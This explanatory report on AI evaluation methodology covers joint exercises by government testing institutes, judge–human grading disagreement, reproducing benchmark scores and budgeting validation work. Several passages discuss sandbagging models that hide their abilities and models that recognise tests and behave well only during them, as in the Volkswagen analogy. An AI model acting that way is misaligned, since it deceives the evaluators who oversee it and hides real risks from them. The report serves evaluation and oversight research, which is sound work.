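Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and an international network of these institutes has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe who did what in each exercise and report finding no later published ones.

| | November 2024 | February 2025, multilingual part | July 2025 |
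|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking |
| What stayed the same | One model, Llama 3.1 405B | Two models, the prompts, the judge and the guide for human graders | For hacking: two models, two benchmarks and the baseline settings |
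| Who ran the main tests | The three participants led the exercise | Singapore in all ten languages, Japan and Australia in one each | Singapore for leaks and fraud; the UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The exercises resembled proficiency tests less than the list of participants suggests. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise. In the February 2025 exercise, Japanese and Mandarin were the only languages in which two institutes ran the same tests. Each of the other eight languages had one evaluator, so no comparison was possible.

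*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs, three in English and two in Japanese, were "sufficiently consistent", but gives no figure. The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with disagreement reaching 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. For one model, the judge rated 41 of 400 Japanese responses unacceptable. Human graders agreed with all 41 and found another 40 that it had missed. Often the judge had passed a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, so the true disagreement may be larger.

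Human graders also disagreed with each other. When a model's answer was rated acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the answers really were different in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the answers were similar but the graders judged them differently. In one case, French and English graders disagreed about whether similar advice on disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to be useful.

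The right answer sometimes depended on where the grader was. The exercise treated a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as an attempt to infringe copyright, but the graders of the Cantonese responses applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. An organiser who sends the same prompt to evaluators in two countries may therefore not be giving them the same test.

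The hacking part of the July 2025 exercise came closest to a proficiency test. The UK, the EU and Australia first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts per task, a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Each institute then changed one setting at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

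Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on the success rate. Temperature had a large effect on one of the two models, whose average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model's score barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out unusual word choices. If two evaluators had tested the first model at different temperatures and published only their scores, readers would have seen a large disagreement with no way to explain it.

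Seah and colleagues' main statistical analysis estimates the effects of the model, the benchmark and the settings, but not of the institute that ran the test. It therefore doesn't show how much three institutes' results differ when they try to run a test the same way.

Judges disagreed with human graders more often on data leaks and fraud than in the earlier exercise. The disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Long records of an agent's actions are harder to grade than single answers. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task.

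None of the three exercises had a known right answer. Each hacking task has a correct solution, but nobody knew how many tasks the models would solve with proper testing, or what share of the chat responses was truly harmful. The exercises measured agreement between runs or between graders. The institutes said they aimed to improve methods, not to score models or each other.

### Reproducing published scores

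A simpler comparison is to rebuild someone else's evaluation and see whether it gives the same score. Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations that AISI created with two partners, requires contributors to run a leading model on part of the rebuilt evaluation and get a score within 5% of the original version's (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). Larger differences need investigation, and they are fairly common because authors often don't publish the exact settings they used.

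To save money, contributors often test only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as they can run for $100. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original version, and a contributor's copy passes if the model's score on 100 of its questions is within five percentage points of that. A faithful copy would fail 23% of the time by chance, while a copy with a fault that lowers the model's score by five points would pass slightly more than half the time. With 500 questions, a faithful copy would fail about 1% of the time.

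The check also depends on the original being correct, because a perfect copy of a benchmark with overly strict tests will pass. Abbas and colleagues report that original versions often have bugs, so contributors also have to read the logs and confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks.

Outside such projects, evaluators rarely have scores to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. The share was only 7.2% among all of the roughly 900 pairs that more than one organisation had reported on, probably because many of those pairs don't have two scores for the same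 metric.

The 5% threshold ignores random error, so even the 51.9% figure doesn't show that half of the published scores are unreliable. In the running example, where a model succeeds on each of 100 programs half the time, two faultless runs would differ by more than five points 44% of the time. Different settings would add to this variation, and readers usually can't check for them. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of results didn't include the temperature and 95.6% didn't include the limit on output length.

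### What agreement proves

If two evaluators disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of them has made an error or used a different set-up. If they agree, each has probably avoided errors of its own, but both may still be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all evaluators of a model share a fault, such as a broken benchmark, and a 20% chance that any one evaluator has made its own mistake, and that separate mistakes never lead to the same result. A single evaluator is right 72% of the time. If a second evaluator agrees with the first, the probability that their result is right rises to 90%, and it stays there if eight more agree.

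The July 2025 exercise had such faults. In one hacking task, the agent had to download a file that the test environment couldn't reach, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed the task on all ten attempts. Another task told the agent to use `encrypt.txt` when the file was called `encrypt.py`, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a stronger model might have worked around some of them. An institute that ran the same copy of the benchmark would probably have got the same failures and concluded that its results were sound. Seah and colleagues found the faults by reading the transcripts.

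When institutes build their own tasks and choose their own elicitation, agreement between them means more, but a disagreement is harder to trace. Starting from a common baseline and changing one setting at a time, as the exercises did, works well for finding the causes of a disagreement.

### What an AI proficiency test would need

A real proficiency test would differ from the joint exercises in several ways.

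- **A known answer.** The organiser would send out known-capability models, including some that lack the capability and some close to the threshold.
- **An independent organiser.** It shouldn't take part itself or supply the participants' tasks and judge, and its income shouldn't depend on their passing.
- **Identical samples.** A company can change a model that it offers online, so the organiser would have to distribute fixed weights or guarantee access to a fixed version.
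- **Ordinary methods.** Participants would use the tools, effort and judge that they use in their normal work, without knowing which models were which and ideally without knowing that it was a test.
- **A tolerance set in advance.** It should reflect the size of error that would change a decision.

In the running example, the model's true score is 50 and the threshold is 45, so an error of five points could reverse the verdict. To give a warning for such an error, an organiser would set the standard deviation at 2.5 points. But a single run's score varies by about 5 points, so many competent evaluators would also get a warning. If each evaluator averaged about four runs, the chance of a false warning would fall to about 5%.

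Access is another obstacle, because the most important evaluations are often too sensitive to share. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and another British group evaluated the model independently, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety results. The paper proposes that approved, secure organisations review such material in confidence. The proposal is for scientific papers, but the same organisations could hold the samples for a proficiency test.

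Cost limits how much such a test can establish. At PaperBench's price of $9,500 per evaluation, sending six models to ten evaluators would cost $570,000 with one run each. If all six models had the capability and an evaluator detected it in every one, that evaluator's miss rate could still be as high as 39%. A round of this size could reveal a serious problem with an evaluator, but measuring any evaluator's error rates would take many rounds.

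Testing only the grading would be much cheaper. The organiser could send every participant the same 100 transcripts, with verdicts already agreed by a panel of experts. At the rates assumed for the transcript audit, this would cost each participant $5,000, or less if a judge did the grading. This test wouldn't reveal broken tasks or weak elicitation, but it would address the disagreement between judges and people that appeared in almost every language in the joint exercises.

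## How long a validation lasts, and when more evaluations are the better purchase

More testing is sometimes a better purchase than validation, and even a good validation loses value as models change.

### Looking for what a model can do

If a model breaks into a program without any help, evaluators can conclude that it is able to, even if they don't know how many capable models their test misses. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what a model can do. They argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have seen a model's best performance.

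A laboratory that wants to find out what a model can do should spend most of its budget on attempts and elicitation. If a model solves a hard task on 5% of its attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success and 60 have a 95% chance. Better tools can help even more. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. With new tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

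Reported successes still need to be checked. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, there is a 45% chance that it will accept at least one of 60 failures. An expert can check a successful transcript in about half an hour, which is always worth doing and doesn't require any control models.

### Relying on a negative result

The meaning of a negative result depends on how sensitive the test is. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) describes an audit for claims that AI systems have acquired new capabilities, and its own results are mostly negative. It relies on a positive control, not the low scores, to show that the audit can detect a capability.

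Even a positive control assumes that the model is cooperating. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that evaluators can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities by observing its behaviour unless the model cooperates. If the model can tell apart everything that the evaluator can, it can work out which answers a weaker model would give and give those, and the evaluator can't tell the difference. A model that draws fewer distinctions can't hide that, because it will give the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator knows are different.

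This is a worst case, because Mahran assumes that the model can compute whatever answers it needs. The sandbagging models in the auditing game did not hide their skills that well, since fine-tuning on one correct answer restored their performance. But because of the proof, a laboratory should still state next to any negative result that it assumes the model cooperated, however many controls it has run.

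Testing a model on many prompts can give good evidence of safety if the harm is common. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts or to half that. Finding no harmful responses to 138 prompts halves the odds of the higher rate, and finding none to 458 cuts them tenfold. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for both. With a judge that misses 23.6% of harmful responses, as the leaderboard's does, the tenfold cut would take about 600 prompts instead of 458. A moderately poor judge is therefore no reason to stop testing if the laboratory knows the judge's miss rate.

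Kaur also points out that at a 1% rate a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful response, by a factor of 1.4. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts, so a single one also favours the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one stronger, only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

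For rare harms, adding prompts soon becomes impractical. If the rate is 0.1%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.77. If the rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve those odds. The budget is then better spent on a test that separates safe from unsafe models more reliably. By Kaur's calculation, one red-teaming campaign that fails to elicit the harm gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate, assuming the success rates used earlier (90% on unsafe models, 10% on safe ones). But measuring those success rates requires control models.

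### An area that nobody has tested

A laboratory can also test for something new. More work on a hacking test will not reveal that a model is good at fraud. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators look only for the dangers they have thought of, and that a model trained on unusual data, such as genomes, might have abilities that no human has.

Suppose the laboratory in the running example has one negative result on its hacking test and 90% trust in that test. It has never tested whether the model can run scams. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the model can, and it could build a rough test that has a 50% chance of working. Both tests have the error rates used before, the losses are the same in both fields, and the laboratory can restrict the model in each field separately. The next run is then worth the following:

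| Next run | Value |
|---|---|
| Control run for the hacking test | 0.67 |
| Second run of the hacking test on the new model | 1.43 |
| First run of the fraud test on the new model | 1.55 |

The rough test is worth more than twice as much as the control run, even though nobody has validated it. Without the test, the laboratory would release the model for that use, so a positive result would change the decision. A broken test also seldom gives a positive result.

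If the chance that the model can run scams were below about 2%, even a positive result from this test would not justify a restriction, so running it would have no value. A negative result is only weakly reassuring, since it lowers the probability from 5% to 2.8%. The laboratory also has to pay for building the new test. The difference between 1.55 and 0.67 is worth $8,800 if a unit of loss is $10,000, which wouldn't pay for many tasks, but $880,000 if a unit is $1 million.

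### Why a validation expires

When a laboratory corrects an answer key or repairs a script during a validation, the fix lasts. But a measured error rate can become wrong even if nobody changes the test, because it describes how the test worked on particular models.

Newer models may fail or pass for reasons that didn't affect older ones, such as a tight cap on computation or leaked answers. They may also become too good for the test to distinguish between them. On FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. By September 2026, about 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had published its corrections in June 2026, so the corrected problems could separate the strongest models for about three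 months.

Models may also learn to recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes a company that thinks its coding assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, the odds can't fall below 1 in 10. The paper compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode, so a test that would have been fair for cars without such software gave misleading results for these.

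A laboratory cannot tell from an evaluation's results that its validation has expired because, as Mahran points out, a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator is good enough to judge the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that the conclusions of audits of AI companies can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when one of them fails. A laboratory could do the same for its tests, deciding, for example, that a validation lapses if a model comes from a new family, uses new tools, scores above 90%, or mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested.

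Maintaining an evaluation also costs money. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls for evaluators to keep their tests secure and maintain them over time, so that developers have less chance to game them. It also describes the precise measurement of AI risk as an important open area of research.

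### Whether error rates carry over to the next model

The best evidence on transfer concerns judges, because labelling one model's outputs and then another's is fairly cheap. Lee and colleagues' recommended correction can reuse old labels only if the judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the answers. Fiedler tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered mathematics and biology questions with known answers. The table gives the results for one of the two judges, Gemma 4 31B. Judge quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores 0.

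| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Judge quality on Gemma 3's answers | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Judge quality on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| True lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Lead according to the judge, uncorrected | −3.8 points | −11.5 points |
| Lead after correction with shared error rates | −5.7 points | −21.8 points |
| Lead after correction with labels for each model | −0.8 points | +13.7 points |

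In mathematics, the judge was about equally good on both models' answers, but using the same error rates for both still turned a tie into a clear lead for Qwen. In biology, the judge was much worse on Gemma's answers, and the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. This was worse than using the judge's uncorrected scores, because the correction divides by the judge's quality and so magnifies any difference in its error rates between the two models. Using separate labels for each model put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead. Results with the other judge were similar.

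These results come from two small models and two subjects in one benchmark, so the size of the errors may not be typical. But other researchers have found the same kind of problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs were less accurate on other models, and that their accuracy also varied with the attack and the subject.

The change was milder in *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of computer-aided design. Five models wrote programs that generate mechanical parts. The researchers then changed some of the dimensions and had an automated judge check whether each part was still correct. Two experts reviewed 800 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had caught all the real failures by GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.5, 95.2% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.4% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ranked the five models in the same order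 as the experts did, but understated Claude's failure rate by 3.7 points. Validating the judge only on GPT-5.5 would not have revealed that it missed some failures by other models.

Laboratories should therefore not assume that a judge's error rates carry over to a new model, but they can check cheaply. Suppose a judge missed 5% of failures on older models. The laboratory labels outputs from the new model to find 30 failures, and treats five or more misses by the judge as a warning. This check has a 1.6% chance of a false warning if the miss rate is still 5%, and a 97% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. If a quarter of the outputs are failures, finding 30 takes about 120 labels, or $240 at the $2 a label assumed earlier. Fiedler notes that needing labels from each model cancels some of the saving from reuse.

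Whole tests are harder to check than judges because the evidence has to come from control models. A new model may differ from all of them, and the doubts about constructed controls also apply.

### Spreading the cost over several decisions

In the running example, a control run added 1.8 to the value of one decision. Suppose a larger control study costs 6 units and adds the same amount to every decision that relies on the test. The study is worth running only if at least four decisions rely on the test, because three would gain 5.4 in total and four would gain 7.2.

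A laboratory can't know in advance how many models a validation will cover. Suppose that with each new model there is a fixed chance that the validation still holds, and that the laboratory notices when it doesn't. With no limit on the number of models, the validation study is worth doing if that chance is above 70%. If the laboratory expects to evaluate only four models before it replaces the test, the chance has to be above about 88%.

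Failing to notice that the test has stopped working is much worse. Suppose the control study came out well, the test then stopped working on a new model, and the laboratory released that model after a negative result. The expected loss would be 18.8, compared with 8 for restricting the model without a test. The difference, 10.8, equals the gain from the control study over six decisions. A check on each new model is therefore worth doing even if it uses up part of the saving.

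Health economists do this calculation routinely, counting the patients whose treatment a study could affect over a period called the decision relevance horizon. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years, and the right figure depends on how quickly new treatments arrive. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, the most that another trial could be worth falls from £37–170 million to £8–36 million when the horizon drops to two years, which is longer than most AI evaluations can be expected to stay useful at the frontier.

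The clearest figures for AI come from Yang and colleagues, who studied how to divide a fixed budget between new design tasks, more programs for each task and more checks on each program. For GPT-4.1 mini, raising the number of checks per program from four to 16 cut the number of programs they could afford from 184 to 48 and raised the squared error of the estimated failure rate by 69%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change lowered the error by 58%. To predict such effects, they ran a calibration that measured how much results vary between tasks, programs and checks, and what each costs. The calibration doesn't show how often the test is wrong, but like a validation, it uses money that could go to more evaluations.

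In nine out of ten comparisons, the calibration correctly predicted whether more checks would help. But a full calibration cost 2.04 to 5.67 times as much as the evaluation itself, and a small one cost 28% to 77% as much. Averaged over the five models, tailoring the design to each model was no better than making all 16 checks on every program. The design the researchers had chosen for the first eight kinds of part also had 13% higher error on six new kinds than the best strategy they tried there, which used a small new calibration.

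Yang and colleagues also give a formula for when a calibration pays for itself:

number of evaluations needed ≈ cost of calibration / (budget of one evaluation × share of error removed)

Full calibration removed 49% of the error for GPT-4.1 mini and 17% for GPT-5.5, relative to a design shared by all five models. By the formula, it becomes worthwhile after about four evaluations of GPT-4.1 mini and about 13 of GPT-5.5. It never becomes worthwhile for the other three models, because the tailored design was no better than the shared one. A laboratory considering an expensive validation could run a small version first to see whether there is anything to gain.

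### When the model is available only briefly

Outside evaluators often work to a deadline. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment takes place. This makes it hard to establish how long evaluators typically get with a model before its release.

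Suppose an evaluator has a model for two weeks. Reading 100 transcripts would take one expert 50 hours, more than half of the working time. If the expert found a faulty script or poor tools, the evaluator would need the remaining days to repair the test and run it again. There would be no time for 29 control runs unless they could all run at once. The auditors in the sandbagging game ran out of time even with 240 hours.

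The evaluator should therefore do most of the validation before the new model arrives. Control runs, task audits and the judge's first calibration all use older models, which are available at any time. This work also stays useful longest, because it can serve every later model. Once the new model arrives, access to it is scarcer than money, so the evaluator should use that time mainly for runs and elicitation, after a quick check of the first few transcripts for faults that would spoil the rest.

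If the evaluator saves every transcript, people can also label outputs and correct grading errors after access to the model ends. But they can't then fix a task that the model never had a fair chance to solve, or find out what it would have done with better tools. So an evaluator who can't check everything during access should check the tasks and the elicitation first and the grading last. This works only if the developer waits for the corrected result before releasing the model, so the evaluator should get the developer to agree to that when arranging access.

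### Questions for dividing the budget

The figures in these questions come from the running example and will change with the prior probability and the losses.

1. Which result would change the decision? If only a positive one would, buy more attempts and better elicitation, and have someone read the successful transcripts.
2. If the decision depends on a negative result, has the test ever detected the capability in a model known to have it? If not, buy a control run before any more runs on the new model, unless there is already strong reason to trust the test.
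3. Is there a serious danger that no test covers, with a probability above about 2%? If so, a rough test of that danger may be worth more than work on an existing test.
4. Is the remaining doubt mainly about random error? If so, repeat the test.
5. Is the harm too rare for any affordable number of prompts to detect? If so, pay for a sharper test and for measuring its success rates.
6. How many decisions will the validation serve before the test goes out of date? Multiply that number by the gain per decision, and validate if the result is more than the cost.
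7. Has the laboratory validated the test before, but on different models? If so, label a small sample of the new model's outputs before relying on the old error rates.
8. Do the best models already score close to the maximum? If so, spend the money on a harder test.
9. Does the new model show signs of recognising the test? If so, neither repeats nor controls on older models will help much, and the money should go to making the test harder to recognise.
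10. Is the model available now, and only for a short time? If so, run the tests and save every transcript. If it hasn't arrived yet, validate.
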